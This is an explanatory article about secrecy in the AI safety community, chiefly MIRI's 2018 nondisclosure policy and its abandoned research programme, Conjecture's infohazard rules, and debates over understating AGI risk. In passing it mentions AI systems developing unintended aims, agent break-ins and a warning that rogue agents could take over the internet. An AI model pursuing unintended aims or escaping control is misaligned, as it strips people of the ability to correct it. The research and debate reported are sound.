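# Self-imposed silence about AGI in the AI safety community

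## What has been kept quiet about AGI, by whom and why?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since the early 2000s, a small but growing number of researchers, funders and forum writers have worked to prevent such systems from causing a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Some members of this AI safety community withheld research ideas that might help somebody build AGI sooner. Many told the public and governments less than they told each other about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it might be.

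The community's central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and the trained system can have aims other than those the score rewarded. In a November 2018 strategy post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared this to evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who like ice cream and invented birth control. If an AI system far more capable than people developed unintended aims in this way, people might be unable to correct it.

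MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the oldest of the organisations in this story. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up the theory, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Conjecture is a London company, led by Connor Leahy, that set out to do alignment research. ControlAI is a campaign group that briefs lawmakers and argues, on its website *Superintelligent AI*, for a ban on developing superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has funded much of the field. Members of the community have done much of their arguing on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The community also overlaps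 with the industry it worries about, because frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ many alignment researchers.

### Withholding ideas and playing down prospects

People who discuss the community's silence often run together two practices that have little in common.

One kind of silence is withholding capability ideas, meaning insights that would make AI systems more powerful or quicker to build. Alignment researchers can come across these without looking for them. Suppose a researcher who wants to understand how a neural network works notices a way to train such networks in half the time. Publishing would help every team able to use the trick, and AGI might arrive before anyone knew how to align it, so the researcher tells no one. MIRI had this kind of accidental discovery in mind when it adopted its "nondisclosed-by-default" rule in 2018, under which results stay internal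 unless someone explicitly decides to release them. Such secrets are technical and are kept from other engineers, rather than from voters or ministers, who could do nothing with them.

The other practice is playing down how soon AGI may come and how powerful or dangerous it may be. People who do this withhold beliefs rather than technical details, and they withhold them from the public, the press and the government. In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, its communications manager wrote that many people at other organisations privately agreed with MIRI that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, but publicly gave "the watered-down version of the message". Several people had advised MIRI to do the same, by staying within the Overton window (the range of views a person can voice in politics without seeming extreme) and building up credibility without losing any by being weird.

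MIRI wanted a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, which gave it a motive to believe that others secretly agreed. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) reported the same pattern from their talks with community members, investors and politicians. They are campaigners too, but they set out the reasoning in enough detail to examine. In their account, the speaker thinks that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but is infeasible, so it is more sensible to press for something feasible. The speaker also thinks that people will not listen to a feasible proposal from anyone who voices too extreme a belief, and therefore chooses words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

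Such speakers chiefly feared losing influence. Some also feared that vivid talk of AGI's power would draw companies and states into a race to build it. The worry about influence had some basis. The 2026 forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction scored lowest on willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. But the trial tested how to mobilise the public, and did not test whether lawmakers stop listening when they hear the word "extinction". In 2023, MIRI found that officials and the public were more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected.

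MIRI kept its research ideas secret but spoke openly about the danger of AGI. In the post that announced the nondisclosure rule, Soares wrote that MIRI saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophes. MIRI did little outreach in those years, but Soares said this was because most of the work inspired by concern about AGI was already outreach, and MIRI thought itself better suited to research. A reason for hiding a training method therefore does not by itself justify hiding from a parliament that AGI may be near.

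### Information hazards

Much of the community's vocabulary on this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set false information aside. The definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis says in *What are information hazards*. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. That weaker label fits much of what MIRI held back, because Soares's complaint was that no one could tell in advance which later ideas an insight might lead to.

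Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to replicate it.

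An attention hazard is harm from drawing attention to an idea or a technology, even when the facts are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing damage and must search for the best ones, so defenders who talk mostly about viral attacks shorten the search. Conjecture applied this reasoning to AI in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Its list of presumptive hazards includes leaking code for training networks faster and letting outsiders learn that Conjecture was interested in using a technique already in the published literature. Anyone could read about the technique, but news that a capable team thought it worth using would lead others to look at it.

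The two silences overlap in attention hazards. The statement that AGI may be ten years away contains no design to copy, but it may draw a general's or an investor's attention to the field. Bostrom recognized that concealment also carries risks. An adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable, and censorship can attract readers to a book. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

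Bostrom's list includes the fear of looking like a crank, which he calls a signalling hazard. Some topics attract crackpots, and serious academics may shun them to protect their reputations. Bostrom identified two harms, undeserved damage to the people who work on such a topic anyway and the loss to society when the ablest researchers stay away. This is as much an argument against tactical silence as an excuse for it, because each expert who avoids the subject of AGI to seem respectable leaves it looking a little less respectable for the next. Soares later made a related argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame and respond to it.

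"Infohazard", the usual short form, can also mean information that harms the person who hears it, as a spoiler can ruin a film. Conjecture noted that people use the word both ways, and Convergence Analysis calls it a misuse to apply the term only to information that harms the hearer. In the debate about AGI, the word has Bostrom's wider meaning and mostly refers to information that could speed up the development of AGI.

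### Who imposes the silence, and when it becomes a lie

Silence is self-imposed when people keep quiet because they judge that speaking would do harm. A contract or an employer can also impose silence, whatever the person thinks. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy too, which Bostrom listed separately as intellectual property hazards. An outsider may struggle to tell whether a lab is keeping its training methods secret to prevent misuse or to stop competitors from copying them.

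Inside organisations, self-imposed silence is harder to distinguish from silence required by an employer. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that restated its infohazard policy, and anyone who deliberately broke the policy, including senior leaders, faced immediate dismissal. The policy was self-restraint for the founders who wrote it, but an employer's rule for an intern who joined later and privately disagreed.

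Withholding a belief also differs from lying, at least if lying means, as it ordinarily does, asserting something one believes to be false. People disagree about how far that distinction excuses anyone. Leahy and Alfour count people who speak tactically as liars, as the title of their essay makes clear. Some readers replied that lies of omission are not lies at all, and Alfour called that answer disappointing in the follow-up *On lies and liars*. OliviaJ, a participant in the LessWrong dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, took a middle position, agreeing that people who leave their full beliefs unstated make honesty harder for everyone else, but saying that the words "lying" and "cowardice" felt wrong. OliviaJ had also become more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

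Conjecture's policy suggests a more useful test than whether someone lied. Conjecture told staff to aim for "meta-honesty", which meant they need not volunteer that they had a secret, but if asked directly they should admit that they had a policy of hiding certain things and explain why. A listener then knows that something is missing and can allow for it. MIRI met this standard when it published its nondisclosure rule. Playing down AGI prospects generally does not meet it, because it works only while the audience believes the mild version is the speaker's real opinion.

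### From early caution to open warnings

The silence was never complete. Yudkowsky wrote openly about the danger for years, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the case in 2014. The number of people speaking, their bluntness and their audience changed over time.

- Before 2018: MIRI was already checking its work for danger. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was safe to release. The theory had no practical engineering in it.

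- 2018: MIRI announced its nondisclosure rule in November. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly. OpenAI's charter also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

- 2023: ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made AI a public subject. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, and Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that a pause would not be enough. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and other public figures in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum by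 asking the guests for their probability of doom.

- 2024: MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. It said that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, and asked people who had long known about the risk and kept quiet to start by talking to friends and family.

- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. ControlAI took the same message directly to legislators, and by March 2026 ControlAI (2026) counted 279 lawmakers briefed.

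- February 2026: Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, accused the community of having spent a decade finding alternatives to telling people about extinction risk. The campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest so far, in London, with about 300 people.

- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead still at the company, agreed in public and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, by the count in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), although Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had given similar odds before. Security specialists who spoke to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, were more measured, and one described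 that summer's break-ins by AI agents as generally security incidents. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, and also that critics saw a bid for market power. All four of the biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

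- November 2026: Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, described a first year running ControlAI's work in Canada. It took in more than 135 lawmakers briefed in person, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement.

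## How did MIRI's nondisclosure policy work, and what came of it?

Under a policy MIRI adopted in November 2018, results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the post announcing the policy that such decisions would usually be based on a specific safety benefit MIRI expected from publication. Research institutes normally publish unless they have a reason not to. MIRI reversed that default, so results that nobody had assessed stayed secret.

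The policy covered most of MIRI's research, though MIRI continued to publish some mathematical work. The secret research centred on a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017.

### Deconfusion research

Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. Soares thought that ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was around 1700. He thought researchers could not reliably aim a very powerful AI system at a task while they were confused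 about what aiming meant.

Logical induction is an example of what MIRI counted as success, though machine learning engineers do not use it. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, even in principle.

The 2017 programme pursued the same goal by building software. Its ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, and they wanted an alternative that was about as widely applicable but produced systems that people could understand and direct. Soares did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning, and wrote that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon".

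MIRI said little more about the content of its nondisclosed work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said the work involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things.

### Soares's five reasons

The first reason Soares listed was that MIRI was in a hurry, because it wanted to reduce the risk of extinction and did not know how long it had. Two of his other reasons were about saving time.

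Soares argued that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most physicists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that readers of its papers often misunderstood their purpose anyway. He also expected researchers to reach important insights faster if they spent less time explaining their work and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

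The remaining reasons concerned danger. Soares thought it reasonable to worry that deconfusion might produce ideas for making AI more capable, and he said that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. Under the rule, a careful researcher who would previously have checked an idea for danger before mentioning it to a colleague could share it at once and leave the check until somebody proposed to publish. Soares saw a benefit in this even when the fear later proved silly.

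Fear of speeding up AGI was therefore only part of MIRI's case for nondisclosure. Its three other reasons for not writing up its work would have applied even if it had learned that all its results were harmless.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its safe results and hide the dangerous ones.

The safe case is interval arithmetic. Computers usually store a number as a single approximation, and small rounding errors can build up. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound. If the computer takes the square root of a number known to lie between 4 and 9, it returns the bounds 2 and 3. This does not make calculations faster or help anyone train a neural network sooner. People use it only to be sure that the error is no larger than they think. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights into alignment were like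 this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to communicate.

Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. The worry is that a sound theory of how to build alignable systems might likewise open up new ways of building powerful ones, including unforeseen ones.

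Soares did not know which analogy would fit MIRI's results. Because he could not tell where an insight would lead, he concluded that MIRI should be prepared to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

Soares recognised that the argument depends heavily on timelines. If deep learning was already close to producing AGI, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's theories into a rival route, and publishing them would do little harm. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it means that his argument about the need to hurry is strongest if AGI was near, while his argument about the danger of publishing is strongest if it was far off.

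MIRI later moved towards thinking AGI was near. In its 2024 strategy update, it reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more inclined to think that dangerous AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a late 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years to AGI. If they were right, the secret research could do less harm than MIRI had feared in 2018, though Soares could not have known that when he wrote the policy.

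### Do researchers think more freely in closed rooms?

Soares reported that many MIRI researchers flinched from having an insight when they had not yet considered how somebody might misuse it. They usually had not, because considering this takes effort. He believed this kept them away from a large area of thought that might include most of the deep ideas they were looking for.

MIRI tried setting up closed retreats and closed rooms where everyone knew that nothing said would go further, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely there, and brainstorming for longer and more widely. Soares said he had noticed the inhibition too. He compared closed research to the "stealth mode" in which some start-up founders work, and noted that much early scientific work was done by people working alone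 or far from their peers.

The effect is plausible, and people working on biological weapons defence face a similar problem, since they cannot openly discuss every threat they want to prevent. But the evidence is the researchers' own impressions. Soares gave no comparison of what they produced in open and closed rooms. The participants also knew what the closed rooms were for, and people can feel that a conversation is going well without getting closer to a solution.

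Retreats may also be stimulating for reasons unrelated to secrecy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that staff had noticed unusually good conversations at small research retreats and presumed that much of the energy came from novelty and a fixed end date. During the pandemic that year, many MIRI researchers lived and worked together in rural areas and felt that their research was moving faster. MIRI wrote that the faster pace led to its decision to turn away from the secret programme.

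### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares conceded that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to:

- attract and assess new researchers, because fewer people would have a chance to collaborate with it
- help researchers elsewhere by sharing insights as they arose
- get scientific feedback from visitors and outside experts
- raise money, because donors would see less of what they were paying for
- run the organisation, because keeping secrets has social and logistical costs.

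He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work to offset the damage to hiring, and he was not very worried about failing to speed up other people's research, but he thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the rest. He also acknowledged that publishing a result late leaves others less time to build on it and may lead them to waste effort finding it independently.

Some readers recognised themselves in the list. One, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's effects and keep it open to correction, replied that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make breakthroughs were not yet researchers and would have learned the field by reading MIRI's work.

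MIRI accepted the drawbacks partly because it was leaving outreach to others. Soares also believed that coherent ideas spread quickly among scientists, as he thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had shown, and that an institute with clear concepts would therefore not need to spend years campaigning for them. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier because at that time it depended more on outreach and had less money. Years later, in the discussion below Soares's reply to a former employee, a participant objected to MIRI being called an advocacy group, pointing out that it had said almost nothing in public for four years.

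### Secrecy between colleagues

That former employee was Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes how secrecy worked inside the institute. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.) Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so the account covers the first phase of the closed research, not the policy as published.

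Many researchers were working on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt misunderstood on several points. He remembered that they had regularly miscommunicated at the time. In a more detailed reply about the secrecy, he recalled that researchers themselves had wanted closed projects. He said project leads could keep their results and directions private, but the researchers then argued at length over whether even the list of participants should be secret. He had wanted them to get back to work, and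 told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. In both accounts, an executive acted as a go-between, but the accounts differ on whether researchers had to use one. No written copy of the rule is public, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

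Other participants argued about whether such a rule could make sense. One called it "nuts" to keep secrets from MIRI's own researchers, because they understood the dangers better than almost anyone and needed to talk to each other to make progress. Others replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell trusted staff only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people sometimes reveal things by accident. One added that an organisation has to set up such rules early, because it may be too late by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret.

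Those replies support keeping technical details within a project more than they support a ban on asking whether a colleague has a project. Taylor argued that the ban hid only who was doing secret work, which would tell a rival almost nothing about how to build AGI, and that MIRI could have let people say "I'm working on something secret" without giving details. The ban is also hard to reconcile with Soares's 2018 argument that researchers should share ideas internally first and worry about safety later. If Taylor remembers the rule correctly, some researchers could not do this in 2017.

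Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, because they thought a real conversation about timelines within the community would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work elsewhere. One person's recollection does not establish what MIRI's policy was. But it suggests how caution about capability ideas can spread to discussion of AGI prospects, even though MIRI's leaders were willing to say publicly that AGI was dangerous.

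### What donors could judge

The policy made it hard for donors to decide whether to fund MIRI. One donor, who reviewed AI safety charities each year to help other small donors, tried to compare each organisation's output with its budget and found that MIRI had published almost none of its 2018 research. The reviewer accepted that MIRI might have good reasons for this, and that refusing to fund secret work would reward researchers for revealing dangerous ideas. But donors who gave money to anyone claiming to have important secrets would eventually fund charlatans.

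MIRI's silence had several possible explanations. Its researchers might have had valuable results that were too dangerous to publish. They might also have failed to produce anything worth publishing, or have enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. The reviewer thought them intelligent and probably sincere, but observed that talented people have often spent years in isolation on pointless work. Large donors could have read the secret research and vouched for it to small donors, but the reviewer had not heard of any such arrangement. The reviewer had donated to MIRI consistently for many years, but decided not to in 2018 because of the lack of disclosure, also noting that MIRI already had a large budget. The reviewer made the same choice in 2019.

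A MIRI-funded researcher who published most of her own work partly defended the policy. She wrote that donors could reasonably judge an organisation by its public output alone, but should not rule it out merely because it also had private output. She said they could treat the secret work like spending on management and ask whether the public results justified the total cost.

MIRI still produced public results, which in 2020 included new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of the available hypotheses is true. But MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a donor could assess the published mathematics without learning much about the programme that had been MIRI's largest focus.

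MIRI's own progress reports were the main remaining source of information about its work, and outsiders had reason to discount them. In late 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. The reviewer gave this little weight, reasoning that charities differ more in how optimistically they describe themselves than in how well they do. That rule is reasonable for readers who cannot check the work, but in this case MIRI's disappointment was a real warning.

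Secrecy did not leave MIRI short of money, despite Soares's fears. It spent $3.75 million in 2018, $6 million in 2019 and slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, when the pandemic added relocation costs. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million in 2020, roughly two-thirds of the support MIRI listed for that year. MIRI may have lost an unknown amount in other donations, but a few large funders could keep the programme going whether or not small donors were convinced.

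### How the secret research ended

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had "largely failed", in Soares's words. He explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Two years earlier he had written that no one involved expected the research to end soon.

Soares did not know why it had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. MIRI gave up partly because he and Yudkowsky felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult they thought alignment was. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few researchers set out to rescue the work. Others moved to different experiments or left the institute.

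MIRI did not release the technical details of the programme it was abandoning, and most of its other programmes were also nondisclosed by default at the time of the announcement.

An employee, speaking personally rather than for MIRI, gave a similar verdict in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. The employee said that what they called the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The dates do not quite match those of the 2017 programme, so the comment may refer to a later effort.

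### What can outsiders learn from the episode?

The evidence does not show that secrecy ruined the research. Ambitious research often fails when done openly too, and MIRI was just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups were publishing. Soares did not name secrecy among the possible causes of the failure. He did list poor execution, and a lack of outside criticism could have contributed to that, but nobody outside MIRI can tell whether it did.

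His main prediction in 2018 was that the policy would cause "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. The later complaint that progress was too slow does not refute this, because an open programme might have been even slower. But the only public evidence for the prediction is the researchers' impressions of working in private.

The harm to other researchers is clearer. When a team publishes a failed approach, others can see where it failed and avoid or fix the mistake. MIRI had spent about three years looking for an alternative to gradient descent, and outsiders learned only that its leaders had lost hope. They could not check whether the theory was wrong or someone with different skills might have made it work. MIRI's older, mostly published research on the foundations of agency has stayed relevant for longer. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser called it a "slam dunk"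 at the time and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency across the field. This is weak evidence for openness, since it is a loyal employee's judgement of a different kind of project, but other researchers were at least able to use the work.

The failure also does not show that MIRI was wrong to withhold the details, because a method can fail as a route to alignment and still contain an idea that makes AI more powerful. This was the danger in Soares's comparison with probability theory. Independent experts would have to read the unpublished work to find out whether it contains such an idea. They could do so under a confidentiality agreement and report on its quality and risks without describing the methods. Without such a review, the episode cannot count as a success for secrecy either, since nobody can identify a dangerous idea that the policy kept out of circulation.

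### What MIRI publishes now

MIRI communicated more after the programme ended. In 2021 and 2022 it held discussions with other researchers and published long explanations of why it thought the situation was dire. A staff member explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had fewer other valuable uses for their time because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. MIRI had also come to believe that more candid conversations in the wider community would improve the world's chances.

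The 2024 strategy update formalised the change by ranking research below policy and public communication. The policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI attributed the change partly to the encouraging response to its warnings in 2023 and partly to having less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Its loss of confidence therefore extended beyond its own failed programme to alignment research in general. One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that the institute still had most to offer through research in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

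MIRI's leaders now publish their views on AGI prospects freely, and Soares has since urged others to speak as plainly. Their openness about technical work is harder to assess. In the update, MIRI promised to expand its research team to communicate its results better, but did not say whether it would still withhold new results by default. It has not published the technical details of the 2017 programme.

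## How do other organisations decide what to keep secret?

MIRI announced a policy of secrecy by default in 2018 but said little about how its staff would decide what to release. In July 2022, Conjecture published its whole procedure as *Internal Infohazard Policy*, copied word for word from its internal document. Conjecture expected its alignment research to turn up ways of making AI more powerful, and it wanted a routine for handling them. It posted the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them and other organisations could adopt something similar. The rules covered only information that might speed up AGI, and excluded anything that was merely bad for Conjecture's reputation.

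### One project under Conjecture's rules

Every project at Conjecture had one of three levels.

| Level | Who could know | What it took to loosen the level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator had to agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other alignment organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree to make it public |
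| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumed that nobody could take the information back |

Suppose a researcher on a public project about how a language model stores facts thinks of an experiment that might also show how to train the model faster. Conjecture advised employees in this position to speak privately to the project lead or the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They could then split the experiment off as a secret project. Anyone could ask for a secret project, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse.

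Leahy and the project lead next decide what information the project covers, where it already exists, who knows it and who should, and which level to assign. They draw up an access document that lists everyone who knows the secret and any facts that members may mention more widely. They also move existing notes and code to a folder that only those people can open. From then on, members should discuss the work aloud rather than in writing where possible.

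If the researcher wants help from a colleague, they ask the project lead first, and the other members can object. Leahy settles any disagreement. He can also veto a colleague whom everyone else accepts, although he is supposed to do this only if he has private information. If a stranger at a meeting describes an idea close to the secret one, the researcher may listen but may not discuss it, even if the two will never meet again. Conjecture called the delay "a feature and not a bug".

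If the experiment turns out to be harmless, the members can try to publish it by going through both loosening steps in the table. When Conjecture posted the policy, it was considering four alignment researchers as outside judges (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth) but was still waiting for people to confirm.

Conjecture fires any researcher who deliberately tells a secret to a friend at another company. Leahy decides whether the leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see his reasoning. If Leahy is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides instead. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, particularly in the first few months, because it wanted to hear about them quickly.

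### Why Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff

Conjecture justified these barriers between colleagues with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or 74%. This falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak.

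This multiplication is valid only if one person's lapse makes another's neither more nor less likely, an assumption Conjecture did not state. Colleagues share training, habits and friends, so their lapses probably cluster, which makes the chance of no leak higher than the calculated figure. In the extreme case, where either everybody keeps quiet or everybody talks, that chance would be 95% rather than 21%. The percentages for each person were also illustrations rather than measurements, so the results are not forecasts. A secret is still usually safer with five people than with thirty.

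Separating the projects does more to limit how much a leak reveals than to prevent leaks altogether. If the 30 people work in six separate projects of five, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, any one project has a 77% chance of staying secret. The chance that all six stay secret is still 21%, because all 30 people have to keep quiet.

They may also make people more reliable, because keeping track of one secret is easier than keeping track of a hundred. For this reason Conjecture kept whole projects secret rather than individual ideas, and accepted that this would include some harmless material. It designed the system to prevent accidents and left protection against spies to later policies.

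Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about work. The company considered adding a "trusted emotional support person" to some projects, who would know the work only in outline. It worried about staff welfare partly because a lonely or stressed employee is more likely to reveal secrets.

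### What counted as an infohazard

Conjecture listed five kinds of leak that staff should presume to be dangerous:

1. code that trains networks faster
2. a new technique that trains networks faster
3. a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture had used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster
5. the fact that Conjecture was interested in using, building or deploying one.

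News that Conjecture is interested in a published technique is an attention hazard, because it can help a competitor choose among the many published techniques, most of which are disappointing. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes the history of machine learning as littered with clever ideas that did not work in practice or did not scale. Competitors who learn that a competent team has picked out a good one have less searching to do.

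How much it saves them depends on who the team is. Another alignment researcher replied to Beren that people make claims about the next breakthrough all the time and nobody listens, but a prominent figure making the same claim in a conference keynote might be heard. Conjecture was a small start-up in 2022, so its interest in a technique would probably have influenced few people. The fourth and fifth items make more sense as rules for a leading laboratory.

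One reader complained that Conjecture had published a process without explaining how to tell which ideas are dangerous. Apart from the five examples, the policy left that judgement to project leads and Leahy. Conjecture had promised to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version on its website, omits that promise and contains no new guidelines. It also leaves out the names of the possible outside judges, although it still refers to a list of them.

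### Admitting to secrets without mentioning them

Conjecture's standard of "meta-honesty" required staff to admit to having secrets if asked directly. In an appendix labelled "not policy", Conjecture gave them advice that is hard to reconcile with this standard. It wrote that flatly refusing to discuss something was sometimes best, but that it was usually "easier and safer to avoid implying the existence of infohazards", which staff could do by talking about other work.

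An employee can follow both instructions by steering the conversation towards public projects and answering honestly if somebody asks whether the company hides anything. But the listener has to know to ask. Somebody who asks what Conjecture is working on and hears a lively account of a public project may think the account was complete, which is the kind of false belief meta-honesty is supposed to prevent.

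Conjecture's example of a conversation at a conference is more candid. Employees could tell a researcher from another organisation that private and secret projects existed, even if they were not part of any. This also protects the secrets, because if only people with secrets mentioned them, an outsider could work out who had one. Conjecture wrote that employees "may" say this, but did not say they should.

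Publishing the policy solved much of the problem for people who read it, since they knew that Conjecture had secrets, but it did not help a journalist or an investor who had never seen it. The other version on Conjecture's website leaves out the whole appendix, including the advice to avoid implying that infohazards exist, so the missing advice does not show that Conjecture changed its mind.

Conjecture's staff could tell each other that they were working on something secret, as long as they said nothing more. This rule was looser than the one Jessica Taylor remembered at MIRI, and Taylor had suggested the same compromise.

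### Slow decisions and one person with every secret

A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, called the policy thoughtful but found parts of it worrying. The policy required everyone's agreement to make a secret project private, which the commenter thought unsuitable for an organisation that needed to move fast. They suggested making one person responsible for the decision or letting a set number of members block it. They also expected outside judges to take months over decisions that would otherwise take days, and suggested asking the judges to commit to a deadline, such as one month.

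Another reader noticed that the restrictions on a secret became harder to loosen as more people learned it. Conjecture's own arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to loosen them, three members will all agree 86% of the time, but ten will do so only 60% of the time. In practice, colleagues talk and can persuade one another, so the decline would probably be gentler. Still, a large project is more likely both to leak and to remain officially secret after the need has passed.

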